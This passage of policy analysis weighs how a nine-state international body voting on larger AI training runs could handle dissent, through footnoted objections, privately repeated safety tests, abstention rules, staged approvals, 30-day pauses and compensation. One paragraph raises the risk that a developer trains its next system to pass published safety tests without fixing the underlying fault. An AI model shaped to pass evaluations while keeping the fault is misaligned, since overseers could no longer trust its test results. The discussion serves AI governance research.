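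AI bodies have begun to adopt similar practices. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* describes procedures for an expert report with advisers from 30 countries. Authors should explain where and why experts disagree, and can note dissenting views. For the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that would aim for consensus but could approve a report by a two-thirds majority and add dissenting notes. The disclaimer in the panel's first report, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), describes "a broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point, but it does not identify the points that anyone rejected.

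These bodies only publish assessments. A footnote to a scale-up approval would accompany a training run that had already begun, so the states would have to address the objection before voting. In the nine-state example, the dissenting state could submit its 12 failed tests a month before the vote, and the developer and its government would have to reply in writing.

Publishing the tests could reveal the institute's methods, and the developer might then train its next system to pass them without fixing the fault. The institute could reduce this risk by letting a few inspectors from other states repeat the tests in private. The other states might also suspect that the results were false. Aarne and Petrie note that governments may dismiss an unverifiable report of dangerous AI behaviour as a trick to make them too cautious. They suggest that special chips could prove what happened during a test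 without revealing everything about the system.

*Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal for letting the public write the principles that govern AI systems, recommends that the body drafting the main text also draft the minority's version, because a different author would tend to write it worse. The minority text would have the same standing as the main text and be reconsidered at each scheduled review. In a scale-up body, a common staff could help small states write technical objections. But that staff might weaken an objection to please the majority, so the dissenting state should have final approval of its own text.

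### Other remedies and their drawbacks

The nine states could count abstentions against a request. If two abstentions were enough to block it, the institute's government would need to persuade one other state to abstain, and would therefore have a strong reason to share its results. To exclude abstentions made for other reasons, such as neutrality, the body could count only those accompanied by a safety objection, but governments would quickly learn to describe other complaints as safety objections.

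An expiry date would work less well for an AI system than for a military mandate, because the developer would still have the trained system after the permission lapsed. The date would have to apply to using the system, and other governments would need a way to enforce it. Approving the training in stages would be simpler. For example, the states could vote at two, four, eight and finally ten times the old limit, and test a saved copy of the system before each vote after the first. If training ran at a constant speed, the first stage would end after nearly seven weeks. A state that stood aside at first could vote no once it had better evidence. But every state would have four chances to demand concessions, and the demands would probably grow as the developer spent more.

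Another option is to let the dissenting state call a pause later. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body can pause a run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, and the run stays paused until the body considers it safe. But either council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could apparently cancel a pause in an American run. A better rule would let any state that stood aside pause the run once for 30 days, after which six of the nine would have to vote to resume it.

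Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips last four years, a one-month pause would waste about $65 million, unless the developer can use them for something else. This is small compared with the expected losses in the example, but a rival might stand aside on every run just to gain the right to interrupt it. Limiting each state to one pause would reduce the harm.

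Compensation could encourage caution or defeat the purpose of the vote, depending on when the dissenting state receives it. Paying a state to stand aside would be the problem described earlier, even if the payment were called compensation. A promise to pay after a disaster would make the developer's government bear more of the risk it was creating. But covering a loss of $100 billion in each of the nine states would cost $900 billion, and a government might not honour the promise after a catastrophe. No payment could compensate for human extinction, the outcome that most worries Scher and colleagues.

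The states could also keep plain unanimity for raising the limit and allow standing aside only for lowering it. A state with a safety objection could then still veto a larger run, and a state that disliked a stricter limit could let it pass. The OECD's experience with tax competition suggests that the abstaining state should still have to apply the new limit, because developers could otherwise move their training there. Abstaining members of the Security Council are bound in the same way, but a state that would be bound anyway might prefer to vote no.

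Under this rule the limit would tend to fall over time. Aarne and Petrie think the opposite arrangement, in which rules can only become more permissive, is often unsuitable because new evidence may call for tighter rules. Their objection also applies in reverse, since new evidence might show that a limit was needlessly strict and one state could still block an increase. Governments that foresaw this might refuse to lower the limit. An end date on each reduction would reassure them, but a state that wanted the old limit back could then restore it by voting against renewing the reduction.
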